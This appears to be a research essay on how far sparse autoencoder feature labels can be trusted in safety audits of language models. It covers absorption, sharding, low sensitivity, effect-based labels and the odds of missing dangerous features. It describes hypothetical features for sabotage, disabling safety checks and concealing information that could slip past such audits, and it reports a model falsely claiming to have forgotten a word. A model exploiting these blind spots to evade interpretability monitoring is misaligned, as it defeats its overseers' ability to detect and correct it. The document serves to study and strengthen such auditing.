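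A low ranking score also does not prove that a feature has several meanings. The artificial data give more direct evidence, since the true concepts are known. In these data, the activity of dominant features had an average correlation of 0.45 with the best-matching single concept and 0.62 with the best-matching pair, where a pair counted as present if either concept was. For less dominant features, the averages were 0.27 and 0.36. Mixed meanings therefore seem to be a problem throughout these dictionaries. A feature's place in the ranking should give an auditor little reassurance, especially as the main test left out features that fired in fewer than 80 passages.

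### Absorption

A feature can also have one clear meaning but fail to fire on some tokens that fit it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B in which feature 6510 fires on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Another feature, 1085, fires on "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens.

The model still encoded the fact that "short" starts with S, through feature 1085. This feature's decoder direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as that of feature 6510, but the feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing feature 1085 affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. After Chanin and colleagues took the "starts with S" component out of feature 1085, removing the rest had no significant effect.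 They call this absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one.

Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Let S be the direction for "starts with S" and H the direction for "short", both of length one and at right angles to each other. If each has its own feature, the token "short" activates both with strength 1, and the penalty is

λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

The SAE can instead give the "short" feature the direction S + H, which has length √2, and leave the general feature inactive on this token. The reconstruction is identical, but the penalty falls to √2 λ, or about 1.41λ. Including S in the direction never causes an error, because "short" always starts with S. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption still helps it by freeing one of its k places for another feature.

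Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four features. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly. They then changed one feature so that it fired only when a more common feature also fired. The SAE's version of the common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, and the SAE's direction for the rarer feature became a mixture of both.

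Researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, hundreds in all, and found more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. All of these tests were about spelling, where they could check the right answer for every token, so the rates may be different for a concept such as deception. Absorption can still occur outside spelling, because it only requires that one concept always implies another. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that does not fire on "Lily" because another feature covers that name.

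Newer training methods have not removed the problem. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found that absorption, including partial absorption, still systematically damages the hierarchies in current SAEs trained on images. Jin, Wang and colleagues, in *C²R*, attribute the problem to training that treats each example separately, and propose adding a training term to select features more consistently across examples.

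Absorption is hard to detect from a label score. Nearly everything that activates feature 6510 starts with S, so the label has excellent recall. Its precision is lower because it predicts activity on "short" and other absorbed words. Papers on absorption usually describe this as poor recall, since they treat the feature as a detector of the concept. An accurate label would have to list every exception, and the exceptions follow no pattern readers could guess.

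A feature labelled "deception" can fail to fire when the model is being deceptive. Suppose a feature for phishing emails has absorbed it, so that when the model writes a phishing email, the phishing feature fires and the deception feature does not. If the phishing feature's examples are all emails asking people to confirm a password, an explainer might label it "account security notices", and a search for deception would not find it. An auditor would expect the "deception" feature to fire on any deception, and so would conclude that there was none. Anthropic's plan to end a session when a high-concern feature fires would fail in the same way.

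### Sharding

Zhang and Wang describe a related fault they call sharding, in which several features have nearly the same decoder direction but fire in different contexts. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for colour in descriptions of women and another for colour at the start of a sentence, instead of a single feature for colour. Only one of them fires at a time, so the split doesn't reduce sparsity, and the standard SAE loss doesn't directly penalise similar decoder directions.

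Their worked example comes from a dictionary of 65,536 features for Pythia-160M. Feature 41902 fires on "the", and feature 46571 fires on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, the first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only 7 times. The two features' encoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.21, while their decoder directions have one of 0.74.

To check that the two features do similar things, Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the model's activity at the end of 18 unfinished phrases, such as "The campaign's central", where neither feature was active. Both directions made "aim" more likely as the next word, raising its logit (the model's raw score for a word before it computes probabilities) by an average of 0.56 and 0.61. Directions from comparable but unrelated features had a much smaller effect. Zhang and Wang had found the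 word "aim" through exploration before this test, so the result shows that sharding can happen but not how often it does.

An auditor reading the labels "definite articles" and "possessives" would conclude that the two features do different things. If the shared direction instead made the model hide information from the user, its features might have labels such as "accounting terms" and "code comments". Someone who switched off one of them could wrongly think they had removed the behaviour. This is roughly the reverse of label collision, since the features have different labels but do much the same thing.

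Sharding is probably less common than the other faults. Among feature pairs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, 21.5% fired at largely separate positions, but so did 80% of comparison pairs with dissimilar directions. When Zhang and Wang also required clearly different encoder directions, only about 3% of the similar pairs qualified. In another check, GPT-5.6 Sol read the contexts of pairs that fired separately and had similar decoder directions. It consistently identified two branches of one broader concept, such as "they" and "he or she", in 16% of these pairs, compared with 3% of the comparison pairs. The examples were insufficient to judge about half of the pairs.

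### Whether a feature fires on new text

Absorption and sharding are specific patterns, but an auditor may only need to know how often a feature misses text that it should fire on. Sensitivity measures this directly. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define it as the probability that a feature fires on text similar to its activating examples. Their test has three steps:

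1. Collect 15 activating examples of a feature from 2 million tokens of text, including the ten strongest.
2. Have GPT-4.1 mini write ten new texts with the same properties.
3. Run the new texts through the model and count how many activate the feature.

GPT-4.1 mini is never given the feature's label, so a bad label cannot cause a low score. In early trials, adding the label made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

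Tian and colleagues tested features from a dictionary of about a million on Gemma 2 2B, and 1,347 of them had labels that scored at least 0.9. Of these, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of their ten new texts, and 23 fired on at most a fifth. Ten texts give only a rough estimate of a feature's sensitivity, so the true figure for some of the 82 may be a little above a half, but chance is unlikely to explain many of the 23. Since the 82 came from an initial sample of 10,000 features, the whole dictionary probably contains around 8,000 features with a high label score and a sensitivity of a half or less.

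GPT-4.1 mini might have written poor texts, so people rated texts without knowing where they came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts. Some of these features may still track a detail that neither the people nor GPT-4.1 mini noticed, but that would make no difference to someone who relies on the label.

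A feature labelled "harmful requests" with a sensitivity of 0.2 would fail to fire on four out of five requests that closely resemble the examples that activate it. An auditor would naturally assume from the label that the feature fires on harmful requests in general, and would wrongly count conversations containing the missed requests as clean.

Average sensitivity fell with dictionary size, from between 0.92 and 0.94 at 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 at a million. The true figures may well be lower, because Tian and colleagues excluded features with fewer than 15 examples and those that often stopped firing when the text was shortened. This removed 79% of the features sampled from the largest dictionaries, including the rare and context-dependent ones that auditors have most reason to worry about.

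### The same meaning in other words

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, used a narrower test. They took texts on which a feature was active, rewrote them without changing the meaning, and checked whether the feature still fired. They worked mainly with TopK SAEs for GPT-2 and compared common features, which were active on at least half of their samples, with rare ones, which were active on 0.5% to 5%:

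| Dictionary | Features kept active (k) | Sensitivity of common features | Sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 features | 32 | 0.998 | 0.650 |
| 12,288 features | 128 | 0.956 | 0.585 |

On a larger held-out set of texts, rare features in the bigger dictionary scored only 0.467, meaning they did not fire on more than half of the rewrites.

Only the k highest-scoring features stay active, so a feature can drop out when others overtake it, even if its own score has barely changed. In one case, a rare feature ranked 128th, the last active place, and fell to 155th after a rewrite that preserved the sentence's content. Across all active features, those closest to the cut-off dropped out 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest from it.

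Huang and colleagues varied dictionary size and k separately to find the cause. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while dictionary size hardly mattered. Tian and colleagues had found nearly the opposite. In their study, sensitivity fell in larger dictionaries, rose when more features were active at once, and barely correlated with how often a feature fired. The two studies used different models, SAEs and kinds of new text. Huang and colleagues also measured sensitivity on activity averaged over a whole text, although they had trained the SAEs on single tokens. Until someone reconciles these results, measuring sensitivity in the audited dictionary is safer than inferring it from the settings.

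The GPT-2 figures may also be unusually bad. In a dictionary for Qwen2.5-1.5B, rare features had a sensitivity of 0.93 even with k at 128, while in one for Gemma 2 9B their sensitivity was 0.65 with k at 64. Huang and colleagues devised an extra training term that keeps a feature ranked above its closest competitors after a rewrite. It raised the sensitivity of GPT-2's rare features on the held-back texts by 8.8 points with almost no loss of reconstruction quality, but it did not help on Gemma.

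A feature can be working correctly when it stops firing on reworded text. For example, a feature for the word "stop" should not fire when a rewrite uses "halt". This becomes a problem if the feature is labeled "requests to stop", because an auditor would then expect it to fire on both. Huang and colleagues excluded features with firing rates below 0.5% from their averages, but Paulo and colleagues estimate that a typical SAE feature fires far less often than that. Huang and colleagues' figures therefore do not cover the features that matter most in a large dictionary.

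Watching a feature for longer may not make up for low sensitivity, because whether the feature fires depends on the wording. A feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 would miss ten texts in a row only about once in a thousand times if its misses were random, but it could miss a harmful plan every time if the model always describes the plan in the same words.

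## Labels for what a feature does to the output

Most labels describe only the text on which a feature fires, but the danger comes from the feature's effect on the output. A feature can fire on exactly the text its label describes and still affect the output in a way that can't be inferred from the label. Detection and fuzzing scores would not reveal this, as Chanin's shuffled dictionary showed.

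Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, but the text before them has no simple pattern. The feature's detection score is only 0.6, and guessing would score 0.5. Someone who saw only the text that activates the feature would call it uninterpretable, even though its effect on the output is easy to describe.

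Paulo and colleagues argue that triggers may become hard to describe in very capable models, because the explainer has to approximate all the computation that activates the feature. Suppose a feature makes a model leave bad news out of its reports, and activates when the model infers that nobody will check them. An explainer would have to repeat that reasoning to see what the activating examples share. It could identify the effect much more easily by comparing reports written with and without the feature.

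### An early test on neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the labels that GPT-4 wrote for GPT-2 neurons in 2023 against both what triggers the neurons and what effects they have. The trigger test covered 300 neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and wrote a sentence containing each one. To measure recall, the researchers collected text on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the active words fitted the label.

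The labels averaged 0.64 precision and 0.50 recall, although they were among the best-scoring in OpenAI's release. One neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

The effect test copied activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose a neuron has the label "years". The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They then run it on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001 instead of 2024.

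Tests of this kind were run for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, swapping whole groups of neurons at once. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. For numbers, choosing by label worked better than choosing at random, but far worse than choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words.

That third method also relies on triggers, and it worked well. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the words accounted for 80% of the effect. So a trigger can predict an effect, and much of the failure probably came from labels that described the triggers badly. Neurons were also poor units to test because the researchers never found a task on which a single neuron changed the answer. The error rates are therefore of historical interest and shouldn't be applied to SAE features today.

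### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues' intervention score, for labels that describe effects, takes four steps:

1. **Collect prompts.** They take 40 passages of 64 tokens from across the feature's activation range, and cut each one off at the first token on which the feature fires. Ten go to the explainer and 30 to the test.
2. **Write the label.** They add the feature to the model's activity at the end of each of the ten prompts and record which next tokens become more likely. The explainer summarises what the feature promotes.
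3. **Generate text.** The model continues each test prompt by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature added throughout.
4. **Score the label.** A scorer reads each continuation, followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and estimates how likely the label is to complete the statement.

The score is

S = Eₓ [ Eᵢ log p(z | i) − E_g log p(z | g) ]

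Here z is the label, x is a prompt, i is a continuation with the feature added, g is a normal continuation, and E is an average. If the scorer gives the label "reputation" a probability of 2% after i and 0.5% after g, that pair contributes log(0.02/0.005), or about 1.4. A label that fits both continuations equally well scores zero.

The comparison is fair only if every feature gets an equally strong push. With a strong enough push, a model may write the same word over and over, which is very easy to describe but reveals little about the feature's normal role. Paulo and colleagues therefore measure strength by how far the push moves the model's predictions:

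σ = Eₓ [ D_KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_I(· | x) ) ]

The distribution p gives the normal probabilities for the next token, and p_I gives the probabilities with the feature added. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. For each feature, a search adjusts how strongly it is added until σ is within about 10% of a chosen value.

In one late layer of Gemma 2 9B, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features with low fuzzing scores were, on average, a little easier to describe by their effects. This is a good reason not to dismiss a feature because its fuzzing score is low. It doesn't prove that good trigger labels mislead people about effects, because the two scores rate different labels, one written from triggers and the other from effects. In early layers, intervention scores were low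 for nearly all features and the correlation mostly disappeared.

Eight tokens are enough to detect a feature that favors certain words, but too few to detect one that makes a model abandon a safety check an hour into a coding task.

### Labels from the words a feature promotes

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tried two ways of writing labels from effects. The first needs no text. It treats the feature's decoder direction d as if it were the model's final activity, and computes how much it would raise or lower each token in the vocabulary:

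w = W_U · LayerNorm(d)

W_U is the matrix that converts the model's final activations into a score for each token, and LayerNorm is the rescaling just before it. In the first method, an explainer reads the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label. The second method runs the model on 32 random prompts with the feature held at a high value, then gives the explainer the tokens whose scores changed most.

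One feature fires mainly on text about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Together, the input and output descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well each label predicted what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. In the trigger test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. In the effect test, a judge saw three sets of text, each produced by amplifying or suppressing a different feature, and picked the set that matched the label. Labels written from activating examples generally did better on the trigger test, while labels written from promoted words generally did better on the effect test, with gaps of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. But in one set of GPT-2 dictionaries, all three kinds of label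 passed the effect test about equally often, for 43% to 44% of features.

Combining the sources usually gave the best results on both tests. But even in the dictionaries where effects were easiest to predict, the best labels passed for only about 66% of features, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. If the judge guessed whenever a label didn't help, the labels were useful for about half of the features.

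Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the trigger and effect labels of 100 features by hand, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of features, and for 23% the effect label was a broader version of the trigger label. For another 23%, the labels covered different aspects of the feature. One such feature had a trigger label about political events and an effect label about days and weeks. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. A search of the trigger labels could therefore miss the effect of roughly a third of these features.

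Effect labels can also cover features that never fired on the labelling corpus. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 2B and built prompts from the words those features promoted. These prompts activated 62% of the features in one type of dictionary and 9% in another. Of the successes, 73% came from a single token on its own after the start-of-text marker and only 12% from sentences that a model wrote to fit the label, which makes the result less impressive.

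The explainer received both promoted and suppressed tokens, but the labels did not distinguish between them. This weakness matters a lot for safety because a feature that makes refusals more likely could get the same label as one that makes them less likely. Writing separate labels for the two lists would fix this with little extra work.

### Features that act through later layers

A list of promoted words is less informative in the middle of a model. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave two scores to 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The input score is the share of a feature's most activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its direction most promotes. The output score measures how likely those 20 tokens become when the feature is strongly amplified. Early layers had high input scores and output scores near zero, late layers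 had the reverse, and middle layers scored low on both. Few features scored high on both.

One early feature fires on "primary", and the tokens on its promoted list are also forms of "primary". Pushing the feature strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The list therefore described the feature's trigger well but its effect poorly. A late feature with a list about hair had an input score of zero, but pushing it produced a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

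Liu and Deng (2026), in *Beyond Activation Patterns*, looked for effects that a list of words would not reveal. Their method uses only the weights of the SAE and the model. It first checks whether a feature promotes a coherent set of words, judged by spelling, meaning and how strongly a few tokens stand out. About a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B passed. This share is approximate because it depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. In Gemma the share was lowest in the middle layers, and in Llama it rose from near zero in the first layers to over 60% in the last.

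Many of the other features may steer attention, the mechanism by which a model brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can draw on, and takes most from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Liu and Deng calculate the match between two features as

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where qᵢ is the query that feature i would contribute, kⱼ is the key that feature j would contribute, and d is the length of these vectors. They flag features that would direct over 95% of a head's attention to just ten features, and features that would attract an unusually large share of attention themselves.

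To check these predictions, they removed flagged features while the model was reading text and compared the effect with that of removing an unflagged feature active on the same token. For the first kind, removing the flagged feature changed the targeted attention a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much, depending on the model and layer. For the second kind, the median was 9 to 37 times. However, each test used the text that activated the flagged feature most strongly, and measured attention rather than what the model wrote.

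Such a feature could be dangerous without promoting any words that reveal the danger. For instance, a hypothetical feature might draw attention away from a safety instruction at the start of a long prompt. Its trigger label might be "document formatting" and its promoted words might look random, so a search of both kinds of label would miss it.

### Cost, strength and combinations

Effect labels can take less computation to produce than trigger labels. For Gemma 2 2B, Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that their two methods need about 140 and 390 times less computation than collecting activating examples. Testing effect labels is more demanding. One pass through a corpus records the activations of every feature, but interventions require separate runs for each feature. If the search for the right strength takes ten steps, Paulo and colleagues' procedure would use up to about 280 billion tokens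 for 12 million features. At the price per token they assumed for Llama 3.1 70B, this would cost roughly $100,000, plus the cost of the scorer. A frontier model would cost more per token, but its developer could probably still afford the test.

Choosing the strength is harder. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, point out that each feature needs its own strength, which researchers currently find by trying many values. The number of similar decoder directions partly predicts the strength a feature needs. In deep layers the prediction was weaker, and the strengths needed were beyond the tested range.

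A feature's effect can even change direction as the push grows. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer" from its strongest examples. They asked the model questions such as whether it was sentient, and counted answers with a disclaimer about being an AI:

| Push on the feature | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
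|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Amplifying the "disclaimer" feature removed the disclaimers, and at +500 the model instead described itself as deep in contemplation. Most of those answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, so part of the change is damage to the output. A feature in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner evidence. Moderately suppressing it cut disclaimers from 97% to 61% and made the model refer to itself as "we" in every answer, while 89% of the answers passed the check. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other clean case, so this kind of switch may be rare.

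They also found that the usual checks for broken text missed some outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal. A judge that relies on those checks could describe the damage as the feature's effect.

Some effects appear only when several features change together. In Qwen, suppressing any one of three features, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimer and wonder, left a recipe for tomato soup intact. Suppressing all three at the same setting produced recipes with meaningless codes in place of some of the content. Across all prompts, these codes appeared in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions disturbed the model equally strongly. Five other sets of three features produced no codes in 360 outputs, though they damaged the text in other ways. Seven outputs are weak evidence, but Gemma 2 2B showed a similar effect. Amplifying three features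 together broke 58% of its outputs on unrelated tasks, while amplifying one of them at the same setting broke none.

Nobody could tell from the three Qwen labels, or from testing each feature alone, that the features have any connection with recipes. If a model could conceal information through any of three features, switching them off one at a time might change nothing, and an auditor could wrongly clear all three. A dictionary with 12 million live features contains about 72 trillion pairs, too many to test. Auditors therefore have to decide in advance which features might work together.

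## How a labelling error becomes a missed danger

Suppose a model has learned to disable safety checks quietly during routine coding, and one feature drives this behaviour. A label-based audit finds that feature only if five conditions all hold. The chances in this table are invented, and each assumes that the earlier conditions held:

| Condition | Chance (invented) | Chance of getting this far |
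|---|---|---|
| The feature is in the dictionary | 0.90 | 90% |
| It fires on the labelling corpus | 0.85 | 77% |
| Its label mentions the danger | 0.70 | 54% |
| The search flags the label | 0.90 | 48% |
| The reviewer recognises the danger | 0.90 | 43% |

The audit misses the feature more often than it finds it, even though none of these chances looks alarming. With perfect labels, it would find the feature only 62% of the time. An audit with five equally good steps would need each step to succeed about 99% of the time to catch the feature 95% of the time.

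### What researchers have measured for each step

Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. To look for a concept, they prompted the model with it, had Sonnet label the five most active features, and asked a person whether any label specifically named the concept. A borough could fail this test because its feature was missing or because the label was poor, so the 60% roughly covers the first three conditions combined. The invented chances for those three conditions multiply to 54%, so they are not obviously pessimistic. Boroughs have names, so they should be easier to label than a habit of disabling safety checks.

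Models trained on chess moves allow a cleaner test of the first condition because researchers know the true state of the board. Shi and colleagues report results from 2024 in which the best dictionaries scored 0.48 out of 1 for having single features that matched properties of the board. Simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activity scored 0.98. The dictionaries scored 0.85 on a test that could combine several features. The model's activity therefore contained the information, but often no single feature captured it.

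The 0.85 for the second condition matches the 15% of features that never fired on Paulo and colleagues' corpus. At that rate, an audit that treated every such feature as suspicious would flag 1.8 million of 12 million features, and reviewers would have no examples to read.

The closest evidence for the third condition comes from the DECODE study, in which Kim and colleagues had three experts diagnose labels from a 16,384-feature dictionary. A classifier then extended each expert's judgements to the rest of the dictionary, and 45% to 51% of features came out as well explained. This range is rough because the extended judgements were not very accurate. A rule that used only scores passed 58% of the features with no coherent pattern as well explained, so auditors can't simply discard low-scoring labels and trust the rest.

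The fourth condition depends on what the auditors search for. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025), a language model selects safety-relevant features from their Neuronpedia labels. Its prompt includes harmful content, deception, privacy leaks and refusals. "Software maintenance" matches none of these. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), the labels ranked most relevant to safety mostly name harmful topics, such as torture, self-harm and cybersecurity threats. An auditor worried about sabotage needs features for what the model is doing, which may have little to do with the topic of the text.

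Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so. A feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer, and amplifying it made the model reveal the word and explain that it could not forget. The obvious search, for labels about deception, would probably have missed this feature. The researchers found it by looking at which features were active on the prompt.

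Some evidence on the fifth condition comes from DECODE, whose three experts agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 to 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They judged labels, but danger may be harder to judge because a feature with an alarming label can serve a useful purpose. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" was one that fires on drugs, credit-card theft, slurs and violence. But amplifying a feature for scam emails made the model write one. A reviewer who read only the activating examples could hardly tell which of these two features to worry about.

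### Many dangerous features among millions of harmless ones

If a model has 20 dangerous features and the audit catches each one 95% of the time, independently, it catches all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To have a 95% chance of catching all of them, it would have to catch each one 99.7% of the time.

How much a missed feature matters depends on what the features do. If all 20 contribute to the same plan, finding one may be enough to stop the release, and the audit would almost certainly find at least one even at the 43% detection rate from the table. But if each feature is a separate danger, the chance of finding all 20 at that rate is less than one in ten million. On average the audit would find eight or nine, and a team that fixed those could easily believe it had fixed them all.

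A broader search would catch more but also create more work. If the search flags 0.5% of 10 million features, people have 50,000 to inspect. At a minute each, roughly the pace of DECODE's experts, this takes about 830 hours, or five months of full-time work for one person. Any large developer could afford that. If the search flags 5%, inspection would take one person about four years. A minute is also probably too short to distinguish the scam feature from the one that helps the model refuse.

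Nearly all of the flagged features would be harmless. If the dictionary has 100 dangerous features and the search flags 90 of them, only about one in every 556 flagged features is dangerous. Reviewers probably wouldn't stay equally alert through all 50,000, so the 0.9 for the reviewer may be too high.

### Why a good average is not enough

If people check a random sample of labels and find 99% accurate, the miss rate on dangerous features could still be anything up to 100%. Suppose that 100 of 10 million features are dangerous, and people check 10,000 labels. The sample contains 0.1 dangerous features on average, and about nine samples in ten contain none. Even if all 100 dangerous features had harmless labels, the dictionary's overall accuracy would be only 0.001 percentage points lower.

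The developer could instead test the audit on features already known to be dangerous. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all n of them is

(1 − m)ⁿ

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate m is below 1%, the developer must test the audit on n known dangerous features, where 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05, and the audit must catch every one. This takes 299 features, or about 470 if the audit misses one. Catching 20 out of 20 only shows that the miss rate is probably below 14%.

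The dictionary in this example contains fewer than 300 dangerous features, so the developer would have to get more from other models, perhaps ones deliberately trained to misbehave. If those features came from a few similar models, they would not be 300 independent tests. Researchers also know about these features because they planted or found them, so the features are probably easier to find than the rest. Even with a true miss rate of 1%, the chance of missing at least one of 100 dangerous features would be 63%.

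### Several features for one danger

One wrong label matters less if an auditor can find the same danger through other features. Large dictionaries often split a concept into several features. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. They also found separate features for treacherous turns, biding one's time and secrecy, any of which might lead an auditor to a deceptive plan.

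Suppose three features reveal one danger and the audit misses each of them 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, it misses all three only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If they all have the same cause, it misses all three up to 30% of the time. For cases in between, suppose that the three features share one fate in a fraction c of cases and are independent in the rest. The chance of missing all three is then

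0.3c + 0.027(1 − c)

and c is also the correlation between any two misses. With c at 0.2 the chance is about 8%, and with c at 0.5 it is about 16%.

The labelling errors seem likely to share causes, because the same explainer usually labels all three features with the same prompt and corpus. If the corpus has no examples of a model disabling safety checks, all three labels may fail to mention that behaviour. Splitting also makes each feature narrower and rarer, and therefore harder to label. Eleven features that each represent part of one dangerous behaviour might get labels about configuration files, test suites and log messages.

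Using several explainers would help, but less than if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

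Panels of model judges have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided only as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole test. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. If misses on the three features were that closely correlated, the audit would miss all three about 13% of the time. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided as much information as 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

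These studies tested models that answered questions or judged text, so the correlations may differ for feature labels. However, Kim and colleagues caution in the DECODE paper that explainers may agree because they share biases. There is also evidence that the labelling model itself may be untrustworthy.

A second dictionary might not provide independent coverage either. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that larger SAEs have high reconstruction error on mostly the same text as smaller ones.

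### Why errors may cluster on dangerous features

The calculations so far give every dangerous feature the same chance of being caught, but many may be unusually hard to find, partly because the concepts they represent are rare. Templeton and colleagues looked for features for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They found that a dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency reached roughly one divided by the number of live features. For their largest dictionary, this is about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features.

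Images show a similar pattern. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), very few of the bird photos showed purple underparts, and the SAE learned no dedicated feature for them. Korznikov and colleagues found the same bias towards frequent features in artificial data.

Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text that did not include conversations in the format Claude uses with its users. Behaviour that appears only when the model acts as an assistant would therefore have been even rarer in that text than in real use.

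A rare feature is more likely to be missing from the dictionary and less likely to fire on the corpus, and if it does fire, its label is based on fewer examples. Suppose an audit misses half of the rarest 5% of features and 5% of the others. It misses about 7% of features overall, but if all the dangerous features are among the rarest 5%, it misses half of the dangerous ones.

Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature may represent something more specific than its examples reveal, and that this gets harder to check as features become more abstract. A model can also express a rare concept by combining common features. For instance, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A model could similarly represent disabling a safety check through features for editing settings, monitoring tools and leaving things unsaid. The audit would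 miss this danger even if every label were accurate, because each label would describe something harmless on its own.

There is some reason for optimism. Templeton and colleagues found that features often respond both to discussion of a concept and to concrete examples of it. Their feature for security vulnerabilities fires on both vulnerable code and text about vulnerabilities. Some of their features also fired on images, although the SAEs had been trained only on text. They called these observations very preliminary. Stories about betrayal and sabotage are common, so an SAE might learn a feature from them that also fires when the model itself sabotages something. The label would probably describe the stories, but a search for sabotage would still find the feature.

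### What the dictionary leaves out

No label describes the reconstruction error, the part of a model's activity x that the SAE's reconstruction x̂ leaves out:

e = x − x̂

Researchers also call this the SAE's dark matter. The model still uses it when it runs.

The apparent size of the error depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Shi and colleagues report that the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Researchers used a related method with 10 million features to trace how parts of another model influence one another, and 39% of the weighted influence ran through the error. Shi and colleagues warn that such figures are not comparable because they measure different things.

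How good a dictionary looks depends on the measure. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2% of the prediction quality that GPT-4 would lose if one layer's activity were set to zero. But replacing that activity with the dictionary's reconstruction made GPT-4 predict only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variation as

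0.186 + 2.708 n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of features. This gives 31% for 16,384 features, 22% for a million and 20% for 12 million. It never falls below 18.6%, but that floor is an extrapolation beyond the dictionaries they measured, and other methods might get past it.

Engels and colleagues also split the error into a part they could predict from x with a linear formula and a remainder. In the middle layers, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the remainder stayed about the same size. They concluded that the predictable part contains more of the features the SAE has not yet learned.

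A better-targeted dictionary may capture some of these missing features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared dictionaries on clinical text and found that general-purpose ones left more linearly predictable error than ones trained for that domain. Auditors could train a dictionary on text that resembles the danger they want to detect, if they can get enough of it.

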